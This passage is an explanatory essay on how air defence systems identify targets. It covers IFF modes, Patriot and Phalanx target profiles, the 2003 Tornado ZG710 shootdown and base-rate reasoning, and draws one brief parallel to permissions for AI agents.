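# What Identification Friend-or-Foe Failures Show About Defining Permissible Targets

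## How air defences decide what to shoot at

An air defence system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and shoots down the ones that threaten whatever it protects. Its crew seldom sees the target, so they or a computer must use its speed, height, course and radio signals to work out whether a symbol on a screen is an enemy bomber, an incoming missile, a friendly jet returning home or an airliner. One aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a radio challenge that a friendly transponder answers if it is working and set correctly. Armed forces have used some form of IFF since the Second World War.

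Fratricide, the destruction of friendly forces by their own side's weapons, is more common than armies long supposed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, attributed 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to it. Military historians had often used a figure of 2 percent for earlier wars, but wherever good records survived, the share was 12 percent of casualties or more. No ground-based missile hit a friendly aircraft in the Gulf War, but only because commanders had forbidden Patriot missile batteries to fire on any aircraft, so Patriot provided almost no defence against enemy aircraft.

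A force that needs its air defences cannot always prevent mistaken attacks by keeping them from firing. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. A written description, partly in software and partly in orders, sets out what an air defence system and its crew may attack. What must that description contain, and what happens when the crew or system encounters something its writers did not foresee? People who write permissions for AI agents, meaning AI models that take actions through software tools, now face the same questions, though the military record is much longer.

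### Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

Patriot is the US Army's mobile, land-based missile system. A battery has one radar, a control station for the crew and up to eight launchers, and it protects troops and important sites against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Crews have little time to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew in that case had about one minute.

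Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, links a warship's radar, computers and missiles to protect the ship and those sailing with it from aircraft and missiles. The crew may have a few minutes to respond to an aircraft, since a plane at airliner speed, roughly 250 metres a second, covers 50 kilometres in three minutes and twenty seconds.

Phalanx is a radar-directed gun fitted to warships as a last defence against missiles. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, trace its development to 1967, when Soviet-supplied anti-ship missiles sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat. They also quote Human Rights Watch, which describes the operator's remaining role with such weapons as accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds.

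### One contact, from detection to launch

Suppose a Patriot radar detects something 60 kilometres away and approaching. The system opens a track, which is its record of one detected moving object, and updates it with each new detection. The crew and the computer then work with the track, not the object itself. The difference usually doesn't matter, but radio interference can produce a track with no object behind it, and any label a person or program gives a track is only as reliable as the track's data.

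The next step is classification, which means deciding what kind of object the track represents. The Office of Technology Assessment describes this as a series of narrowing questions. In its example, a gunner who sees a warm blob through a thermal sight asks whether it is a rock or a vehicle, then whether the vehicle has wheels or tracks, and, if it has tracks, whether it is a tank or a troop carrier. For Patriot, the candidates include aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions and so threaten the battery. The computer sorts them largely by how they fly, comparing the track with stored criteria.

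Air defences identify an object by deciding whose side it is on, or whether it is civilian. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the doctrine for all the American services, divides the methods into positive and procedural identification. Positive identification relies on evidence from the object, such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting or a known point of origin. Procedural identification relies on conduct. An aircraft counts as friendly while it keeps to the agreed route, height and timing, but may count as hostile if it breaks the rules and nobody has positively identified it. Commanders can also allow one aircraft's identity to extend to others flying in formation with it. According to the doctrine, this "guilt by association" raises the risk both of shooting friends and of sparing enemies.

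The terminology varies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the *result* of identification a "classification", and the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) puts the steps in another order: first friend, foe or neutral, then the type of platform, then its intent. More importantly, knowing what something is does not establish whose it is, or the reverse. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of analysts who study photographs of an enemy's interior. They can assume that every vehicle is hostile, so they need only work out what each one is. A tank crew in battle, however, may be quite sure that it is looking at a tank but have no idea whose. Nationality does not always settle whether an aircraft may be attacked, either. Joint doctrine notes that civilian aircraft, including those an adversary operates, may use international air corridors until the proper authority closes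 the route.

With missiles, deciding what an object is seems to settle whose it is, because a ballistic missile descending on a battery is, for practical purposes, always hostile. This is dangerous because a computer that misclassifies a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile also gets its allegiance wrong. Evidence about allegiance can in turn affect how an object is classified. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot criteria for recognising hostile missiles in 2003 included the lack of an IFF response.

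The crew then works with a label. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a U.S. Army manual chapter, lists the labels as unknown, friendly and hostile. An older U.S. Army manual divides friendly aircraft into "friend", "true friend", "assumed friend" and "special friend", which at least records how strong the evidence was.

Forces may fire on an object labelled hostile only if their rules of engagement also allow it. These directives set out when and within what limits forces may fight. They can forbid firing at a target beyond visual range, for instance, or across an international border. They also determine whether to presume an object friendly or hostile when the evidence is ambiguous. Under American rules, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The doctrine also separates the authority to assign an identity,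 to order a battery to prepare an engagement, and to approve the engagement itself, so a different officer may hold each.

If the decision is to fire, the battery's computer sends a launch command to a launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio. The computer then steers the missile towards the target until the missile's own seeker picks the target up. The fuse arms near the end of the flight. Even then, the crew can abort the missile.

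The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed past fratricides and found that mechanical failure alone explained very few of them. Most followed a series of mistakes, and correct information at any point in the series could have prevented them. The office cites a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide disappeared entirely when forces had either perfect knowledge of where everyone was or perfect IFF. Real forces have neither, so they combine imperfect versions of both.

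### Challenge and reply

IFF uses an interrogator, operated by the side that may shoot, and a transponder in the aircraft. The interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar beam. It sends a pair of radio pulses at 1,030 megahertz, and the gap between them indicates the kind of question, or mode. The transponder replies at 1,090 megahertz in all directions, and the interrogating side matches the reply to a track by the direction of the beam.

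In the older modes the answer begins and ends with a framing pulse, the two of them 20.3 microseconds apart. Between them lie up to twelve slots, each with a pulse or without one, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible codes. That is enough to indicate which aircraft is answering as well as that it is a friend. (The odd interval is an accident, by the oral history of the US Naval Research Laboratory. The designers wanted slots of 3 microseconds, the first delivery of parts came out at 2.9, and nobody waited for new ones.)

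The Office of Technology Assessment gives the pulse timings in the table below. RF Cafe, a reference site for radio engineers, is the source for the use of Mode 2 in carrier landings.

| Mode | Challenge | Encrypted | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two pulses, 3 microseconds apart | No | Military identification; all coalition aircraft used it in Iraq in 2003 |
| 2 | Two pulses, 5 microseconds apart | No | Military identification, including approaches to carriers in bad weather |
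| 3 | Two pulses, 8 microseconds apart | No | Air traffic control, military and civil (the civil name is Mode A) |
| 4 | Four timing pulses, then up to 32 coded pulses | Yes | Secure identification of friends |
| 5 | A newer military waveform | Yes | Successor to Mode 4 |

Encryption protects both the challenge and the reply. A simple transponder answers anyone, so an enemy who sends the right pulses can make friendly aircraft give away their positions. A Mode 4 transponder ignores a challenge if its coded part is wrong. An unencrypted reply is also easy to copy, and an enemy who records or guesses a valid reply can pass for a friend. A U.S. Army manual for shoulder-fired missiles reflects this weakness: when an aircraft answers only in unencrypted Mode 3, the gunner hears a tone that means "possible friend".

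Mode 4 dates from the 1960s. The Pentagon set a deadline of 30 June 2020 for moving every system to Mode 5 (Breaking Defense, 2020), and that month it stopped generating the cryptographic keys that Mode 4 needs, according to the equipment maker RTX. Mode 5 adds a "lethal interrogation", a last challenge just before firing that can get a reply from a transponder even when its crew has left it on standby. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal year 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that both Patriot and Aegis still had to improve their use of this challenge.

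None of these modes can confirm an enemy. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because only the friendly side has the key if security holds. An enemy will not answer a Mode 4 challenge, but neither will an airliner, which doesn't carry the equipment, or a friendly aircraft with a dead power supply or the wrong codes. Friendly pilots may also choose not to reply. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they had switched their transponders off on entering enemy airspace, for fear that a challenge would reveal them. According to the shoulder-fired missile manual, a wrong reply or none produces a string of short beeps that mean "unknown", and the manual lists no tone for "enemy". IFF can therefore only separate friends from unknowns, and finding the enemies among the unknowns takes other evidence, such as the object's own radar emissions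 or visual identification.

### Who has to act: semi-automatic and automatic modes

Air defence weapons also have operating modes, which are unrelated to the numbered modes of IFF. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the clearest account for Patriot. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes the decision as a four-step cycle. First, the radar detects and classifies the object, and the crew combines this with outside information to try to answer two questions, "What is it? Whose is it?" Second, the crew applies the rules of engagement and judges whether the object is hostile and a valid target. The third step is the decision to fire, and the fourth is the shot.

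The operating mode changes the third step. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. So if the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, the battery shoots the object down only in automatic mode.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders facing a nuclear attack would have tolerated a lot of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where classification and identification errors are much more likely. Early studies in which Hawley took part supported the view that Patriot's algorithms were too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual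 or ambiguous cases. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use automatic mode.

Engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and too complicated for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came away trusting it. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few ways to influence the engagement logic short of stopping a shot.

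Patriot and Aegis can also automate earlier steps by assigning identities to tracks without a person. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that this can reduce the crew's workload and speed up identification in crowded airspace, but they warn that it can also lead to mistaken identity, friendly fire and attacks on civilians, or mistakenly protect an enemy. A crew that uses both automatic identification and automatic firing leaves nearly the whole decision to the target profile (the measurable conditions under which the system applies force) and to whoever wrote it.

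## Target profiles and the objects they wrongly include

A radar measures an object's position, speed, direction and echo strength, but not whether the object is an enemy missile. An air defence computer therefore cannot follow the order "shoot enemy missiles". Somebody has to choose measurable conditions to stand in for what the force wants to attack, and the system fires at whatever meets those conditions.

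Richard Moyes examined this substitution in *Target Profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons. He begins with two ways of specifying a target. An artillery officer specifies a place and a time, and the shell lands there whether the place holds a tank, a barn or nothing. The user of a naval mine or an automatic anti-missile gun specifies a kind of object, and the weapon's sensors determine where and when the force arrives. Such weapons need a target profile, the condition that triggers the weapon. This may be a weight (many landmines), the shape of a heat source (some anti-tank weapons), a sound (certain torpedoes) or a radar signature (some missile defences).

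The intended target class is the set of things the people in charge want the weapon to attack. Moyes calls a target profile "always only an approximation of intent", and his clearest example is a landmine.

### A weight that stands for a person

International law describes an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but the mine contains nothing that could detect a person specifically. In a common design, the mine explodes when something heavier than 10 kilograms presses down a plate supported by a spring. The target profile is therefore "heavier than 10 kilograms", which includes soldiers, farmers, small children, sheep and cars. An anti-vehicle mine needs a heavier load, 150 kilograms in Moyes's illustration. That excludes almost everyone on foot but still includes school buses as well as army lorries.

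Suppose an engineer tries to improve an anti-personnel mine by raising its trigger threshold from 10 kilograms to 60. Young children and most dogs no longer set it off, but a lightly built soldier doesn't either. At 90 kilograms, most civilians and many soldiers are too light to trigger it. No threshold can distinguish a soldier from a farmer of the same weight, so the engineer would have to add another sensor, or someone would have to control what comes near the mine. Moyes cites a rule in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, that allows certain landmines only in marked, monitored areas with fencing or another barrier to keep civilians out. These restrictions reduce the number of civilians who meet the target profile without changing the profile itself.

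The weapon wrongly attacks objects that match the profile but are not intended targets, and it misses intended targets that do not match. If the designer keeps the same measurements, widening the profile reduces misses but adds wrongful attacks, and narrowing it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a measurement that better distinguishes intended targets from everything else.

A profile can be very narrow. Moyes mentions a weapon that recognises individual enemy ships by their recorded sounds. Few other objects will match, but the weapon is useless against a ship nobody has recorded, and it may miss a recorded ship whose sound has changed, for example after propeller damage. A weapon with a crude profile has wider uses but needs tighter control over where and when people switch it on.

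Moyes concludes that a commander has to know everything in P, including the things nobody means to attack. He imagines a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If its makers test it only on armoured vehicles and tell the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, they have described the tests accurately, but he will be badly wrong about what the weapon will do on a road that civilians also use.

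### Phalanx and the fast-approaching object

The Phalanx gun has a profile almost as simple as the mine's. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, one radar searches around the ship and usually detects an approaching object at about 6,000 yards (5.5 kilometres). A tracking radar takes over at about 4,600 yards, and the gun opens fire at 2,000 yards, at 3,000 rounds a minute in the early versions. The tracking radar also follows the outgoing bullets so the computer can correct the aim until their path meets the object's. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the distance from detection to the first shot in about twelve seconds, and would hit the ship six seconds later.

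The radar supplies the object's position and its closing speed, which it gets from the Doppler shift (the change in frequency of an echo from a moving object). The computer can use these to work out whether the object threatens the ship, and an object that approaches fast on a threatening course counts as a target. When Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS Missouri in February 1991, the Missouri's own Phalanx was tracking but did not fire, because neither missile came close enough.

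Phalanx does not use IFF, so a friendly reply has no effect. Its profile also has no condition for the type of object, its nationality, whether people are inside it or what lies behind it. These omissions matter little on an empty sea, because hardly anything except a missile flies fast at a warship. But the original radar was liable to mistake the speed of a helicopter's rotor blades for the speed of the helicopter, so a slow helicopter could appear fast. A later radar corrected this.

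Crews knew that the gun's target profile could include aircraft that were not hostile. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. His crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile struck, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. Brindel was explaining a disaster aboard his own ship, so he had reason to make his precautions sound sensible, but his worry fits the design of the gun. The wide profile made the Stark more likely to miss a threat, not less, because the crew could not leave such an indiscriminate weapon in automatic mode in airspace that neutral aircraft used.

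Three Phalanx accidents often appear together in lists of autonomous weapon failures. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and they involved different kinds of failure.

In October 1989 the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso took part in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia. Shrapnel or projectiles from its Phalanx gun killed an officer on USS Iwo Jima, another American ship in the exercise, and hit a second sailor, who survived. Writers often say that the gun had shot down a target drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. If so, its target profile included debris, since wreckage can keep the speed and heading of the object it came from. But a news report from that week, which carries the Navy's statement, confirms only that the gun's fire hit Iwo Jima and gives no cause.

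The second accident is better documented, though the accounts disagree. On 25 February 1991 the Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait and launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that creates false radar echoes to draw missiles away. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles off with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun fired a burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. The Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* reports no casualties and places the accident during the Silkworm attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down one of the missiles. Naval Gazing puts it a few hours later and reports that one man was slightly hurt. It takes the timing from the historian Paul Stilwell, whose account it describes as the most detailed.

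The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* also gives the later time, and it explains the alarm. Iraqi troops had dynamited an oil well, and the crew of another British destroyer saw the smoke and warned the other ships that a missile was probably on its way. The later time seems more likely to be right because it comes with details that the official version lacks, such as which ships had already left. If so, the destroyer's crew mistook smoke for a missile launch, the Missouri fired chaff against a missile that did not exist, and the Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff.

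It is harder to say whether the Jarrett's gun was faulty. The Department of Defense says that it "malfunctioned" but gives no reason. A chaff cloud soon slows to about the speed of the wind, so a gun that fires only at fast-approaching objects should have ignored it, which suggests a fault. But the chaff may have produced echoes that met the gun's conditions just after launch, in which case the gun worked as designed and the profile was to blame.

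Neither the Iwo Jima nor the Missouri was the gun's target. A target profile describes what to shoot at, but the fire can also kill people beyond the target. Moyes considers adding conditions that stop a weapon from firing, so that the rule becomes "attack x, unless y is near". He is generally wary of them because they shift the burden of looking protected onto civilians and friendly forces, and because commanders may take more risks if they rely on the weapon not to fire. He finds such a condition manageable for a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the setting is fairly controlled and aircraft can appear there in only a few ways. A similar condition for friendly ships would have addressed the accidents of 1989 and 1991 more directly than any change to the definition of a missile.

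### The aircraft and the target it was towing

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri used its Phalanx to shoot down an American A-6E Intruder that was towing a practice target for the ship. The two crew ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes. According to Naval Gazing, no ship's Phalanx shot down a hostile missile until 2024, so for almost 28 years the Intruder was the only thing a ship's Phalanx had shot down apart from test and practice targets.

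Japan's Defense Agency blamed human error for the 1996 downing of a U.S. Navy plane by Japanese forces. It found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake, as The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported in October. Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reports that the head of the Japanese navy also blamed the crew and ruled out mechanical failure. The day after the incident, The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) had quoted a Japanese defense official as saying that mechanical failure might have been the cause, and other officials as saying that the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not hit the plane. The agency's finding is the best evidence available and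 supersedes those first reports.

However, it does not explain why the gun engaged the aircraft. Naval Gazing says the radar locked on to the A-6 instead of the target. A towed target flies at the same speed and on much the same course as the aircraft towing it, so no condition about speed or course can distinguish them. They differ in position, with the aircraft arriving first, so the exercise depended on somebody waiting until it had passed before giving the order to fire.

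How long the officer needed to wait depends on the length of the cable. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, American officials put the distance at about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese official put it at 100 metres. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, or 175 metres a second, a 2.5-mile cable puts the target about 23 seconds behind the aircraft, which is long enough for a careful officer. At 100 metres the gap is little more than half a second, and hardly anyone could have timed the order safely. The finding that the officer fired too early therefore makes more sense if the cable was long. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that let the operator see the target, so the crew has at least one piece of evidence that doesn't come from the radar.

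### The shooting down of Tornado ZG710

Patriot's profile for anti-radiation missiles had more conditions than the Phalanx profile, including an IFF condition, and it still included a friendly aircraft. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, two RAF Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent.

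A US Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The crew challenged the object by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The RAF's Board of Inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's summary traces the mistaken symbol to the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were based on the many such missiles available worldwide. The Board described these criteria as "very broad", and ZG710's flight path met them when the aircraft began descending towards the base.

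In his MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, Scott McCarthy (2013) explains this breadth by noting that the Army stations Patriot all over the world, so its computers have to recognise missiles that fly in many different ways. He describes the Tornado's approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives steeply. On radar, an aircraft that comes from the direction of the enemy and dives towards a point near the battery looks much like a missile aimed at the battery.

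The Board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. Different people had written the procedure for bringing friendly aircraft home and the description of hostile missiles, and some flights that followed the procedure would also fit the description. On those flights, only an IFF reply kept a friendly aircraft out of the missile category. The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the attack. The other Tornado got home, and The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, notes that it had working IFF.

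Several checks might have revealed the silent transponder or made up for it. The Board's findings, with McCarthy's comments on the codes, explain why each one failed:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Encrypted reply (Mode 4) | The battery's interrogator worked, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply |
| Unencrypted reply (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes. They normally arrive over the data link, and without it the crew had to obtain them elsewhere and enter them by hand |
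| Cockpit warning | Some power failures did not set it off, so the aircrew thought the IFF was working |
| Ground check | Ground crew tested only Mode 4, before engine start, and it passed |
| Check on departure | A British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault |
| Information from other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its only contact with headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
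| Route home | The planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account |

The crew had about a minute. The Board considered that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An aircraft on its way to a runway can look like a missile aimed at the battery's radar for part of its descent, but it has to level out or turn at some point, while the missile keeps coming. A criterion that required the match to last longer would have included fewer aircraft, even with the same limits on speed, height and angle, but every extra second would also have given a real missile more time to arrive.

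The Cove gives a longer period of three minutes between classification and the destruction of the aircraft, but this includes the flight of the Patriot missile. The Board is the better source for what the crew faced. It also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on those specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Like the software, the training was broad, so the crew was poorly prepared to doubt the symbol.

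The profile was only partly responsible for the accident. The Board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them, and a working power supply in the aircraft would have been enough to prevent the accident. Other investigations have produced similar lists. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another in December 2024, Navy investigators blamed a rapid series of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment. The profile differs from the other factors in the Tornado case because it worked as designed. An inspection could have found the dead transponder and the absent radio equipment, but an inspector who checked the classification software against its specification would have passed it.

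### Attacked under an exception for missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that Patriot's role was to defend against ballistic missiles and that it had no assigned air defence role, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. On paper, this looks almost as safe for pilots as the 1991 ban on firing at aircraft.

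The self-defence exception undid the protection in 2003. Its purpose was narrow and hard to object to, since a battery that loses its radar can protect nobody. But the crew could apply it only by relying on the label on the screen, which came from the profile. The exception was meant to cover T, the real anti-radiation missiles, but in practice it allowed fire at everything in P. An aircraft that the computer classified as an anti-radiation missile therefore lost any protection it had as an aircraft. The Board found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, and that those rules were "not robust enough" to protect a friendly aircraft that had received the wrong label.

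The same thing happened later in the campaign, when a Patriot battery fired on an F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Both aircraft were attacked under permissions that mentioned only missiles.

Because the exception concerned the battery's own survival, it applied when crews had the least time to think, and their training encouraged them to use it early. Its criteria were also very broad, and this battery had almost no outside information to correct them. Any one of these problems might have been tolerable by itself. Broad criteria do less harm when the crew has ten minutes and a good view of the airspace, and a one-minute decision is less dangerous when very few friendly objects can meet the criteria.

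Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, so the rules could have required more than a label, such as some sign of an enemy aircraft in a position to launch one. This battery would have struggled to follow that rule, because it was cut off from the units that knew what was flying where, and McCarthy thinks the radio relay was too slow for an identity check during the engagement. That is a reason to restrict the exception for a battery this isolated. The Cove article likewise argues that Australian Army commanders should adjust the rules of engagement when an air defence unit is operating in isolation.

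The opposite error also occurred in the war. The Defense Science Board counts three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot. In the third, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The crew's description of a hostile radar also fit a friendly one, much as the battery's description of a hostile missile also fit a friendly aircraft.

### Would criteria fitted to Iraq have worked?

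The Board thought the classification criteria should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq. The Cove article also recommends matching them to the known threat as closely as possible, which would require intelligence staff to keep revising them.

According to McCarthy, the crew could have typed narrower criteria into the computer through its tabular displays if battalion headquarters had told them what to enter. He cites no source for this, but it is consistent with his account of how batteries normally receive such settings, over the data link. Without that link the change was harder but apparently still possible, because a voice relay too slow to identify an aircraft within a minute is fast enough to pass on a list of settings hours or days beforehand. McCarthy faults headquarters for not using the relay this way.

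It is less clear that tighter criteria would have saved ZG710. That depends on whether the aircraft's descent resembled the flight of the missiles Iraq was thought to have, and the Ministry of Defence summary does not compare them. If one of those missiles dived at a similar speed and angle, a profile that fitted it perfectly would still have included the Tornado. Narrowing P to match a smaller T removes only the wrongly included objects outside the new boundary. The Board's judgement is plausible, since the Board saw evidence that the summary omits, but readers cannot check that judgement from the summary.

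The main objection to narrow criteria is that the enemy may use a weapon they don't cover. Criteria that fit the known Iraqi missiles would offer no protection against one that Iraq had bought or modified in secret, and the battery would discover the gap only when it was hit. Such surprises have happened often enough to take seriously. According to Naval Gazing, the aircraft that struck the Stark was a business jet that Iraq had modified to carry Exocets, a type few people would have listed as an anti-ship threat. A reader's comment on the same blog says that a missile damaged the Israeli warship Hanit in 2006 because the Israelis did not believe that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles. The Defense Science Board notes that Iraq's ballistic missiles in 2003 were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had done. Criteria fitted tightly to the 1991 missiles could therefore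 have been wrong in 2003.

McCarthy recommends criteria that are "neither too broad nor too narrow", which is hard to dispute but gives a planner no way to find the right width. That depends partly on how likely each kind of error is and how much harm it would do. A battery that misses an anti-radiation missile could lose its radar and some of its crew, and the troops behind it could be left open to ballistic missiles, at a time when commanders feared chemical warheads. A wrongful shot destroys an aircraft and kills the people in it. Both harms are too serious to ignore, so very broad and very narrow criteria both look bad.

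The objection loses some of its force if the computer can use the worldwide criteria to raise an alarm and the narrower, Iraqi criteria to decide which objects the crew may shoot on the label alone. If an object met only the broad criteria, the crew would make a second IFF challenge, call over the relay and track it for a few more seconds. The Board itself judged that more seconds of tracking would probably have been enough for the Tornado. A new kind of missile would also gain those seconds, and if it were fast enough, the delay might be fatal. The trade-off therefore remains, but the crew would respond late to an unexpected missile, whereas the narrow profile alone would have given them no warning at all.

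Another remedy requires no guess about the enemy. The coalition could not be sure what Iraq would fire, but it knew where its own aircraft would fly because it had written the procedures. The Board found that ZG710 might have taken a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered the batteries' positions and the likely arcs of their missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. Like the fence around the minefield, corridors let the profile stay broad while keeping friendly aircraft out of the places where they would match it. An enemy who learns of a corridor can try to send a missile down it, so planners would have to keep the routes secret or change them, and an aircraft that is damaged or off course may not be able to follow one. Even so, this seems the better first step. Planners discover mistakes about the enemy's weapons only in an attack,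 but the air staff could have found the clash between its landing procedure and the Patriot criteria by comparing two documents.

The published British recommendations were mostly about the aircraft and the airspace. The criteria belonged to the US Army, and the Board asked British liaison officers to follow up whatever the Americans did. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF challenge and reply after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should work for every kind of IFF failure. Both measures would make it less likely that a friendly crew flies home without knowing that its transponder is not replying, but neither would narrow the profile.

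## What a missing friend-or-foe reply proves

The crew that shot down the Tornado had challenged it by IFF and received no reply. That was some evidence that the aircraft was an enemy, because an enemy cannot answer an encrypted challenge and most friends do. The strength of that evidence depends on how often friends fail to answer and how many friends and enemies are flying, neither of which is shown on a crew's screen.

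A reply reaches the screen only if the transponder, the interrogator and the codes on both sides all work, and the software attaches the reply to the correct track. If any of these fails, a friendly aircraft's track shows no reply, just as an enemy's would, or that of an airliner working normally.

Even in hindsight, people can easily lose track of which end failed. The RAF's Board of Inquiry into the Tornado accident found that the battery's interrogator worked. Yet Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a commentary published almost twenty years after the accident, leaves open whether the aircraft's transponder or the battery's receiver was at fault.

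If a transponder fails, a crew gets no reply from one friendly aircraft, but if its own interrogator fails, it gets no reply from any of them. Silence is then no evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because friends and enemies are equally silent. Sometimes a crew can tell which failure has happened. If it has 40 aircraft in view that it knows to be friendly and 38 of them answer, its own equipment works and about 5 percent of friends are silent. If none of the 40 answers, the fault is almost certainly its own. But the crew can only make this comparison if it has another source of information about who is flying, and the battery that hit the Tornado had almost none.

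### Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties

Defense Science Board figures put Patriot's mistakes in proportion. In the 30 days of the 2003 campaign, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and the coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units in the field. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. They also engaged two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

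The two aircraft account for one in 20,500 sorties (two of 41,000), but 18 percent of engagements (two of eleven, with missiles making up the other nine).

Both figures are correct. A pilot about to take off wants to know how likely a friendly aircraft is to come under fire from its own side, and the answer is 1 in 20,500. A crew about to fire wants to know how likely the object in front of it is to be friendly, and for Patriot in 2003 the answer was nearly one in five. (Eleven cases are very few. A standard 95 percent interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 percent to 52 percent.)

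The 18 percent depends heavily on how many real missiles there were. If Iraq had fired 900 and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, only 2 of 902 engagements would have been wrong, or 0.2 percent, with the same software and crews. The Defense Science Board's diagnosis is similar. It describes Patriot's largely automatic protocol as designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a campaign with a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio".

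The number of opportunities for error makes the 1 in 20,500 figure less reassuring. Multiplying 41,000 sorties by 60 fire units gives 2.46 million pairings of a sortie with a fire unit. No fire unit detected every flight, but each could detect the same aircraft many times, and the Defense Science Board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". At a rate of one mistake per million chances, a force with 2.46 million chances should expect two or three mistakes.

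The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF of the time, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises before the war. The panel remained puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. Its public summary gives no failure rate, so any calculation has to assume one.

### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

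odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if enemy ÷ chance of the evidence if friend)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help distinguish a friend from an enemy, and a large ratio means it points strongly to an enemy.

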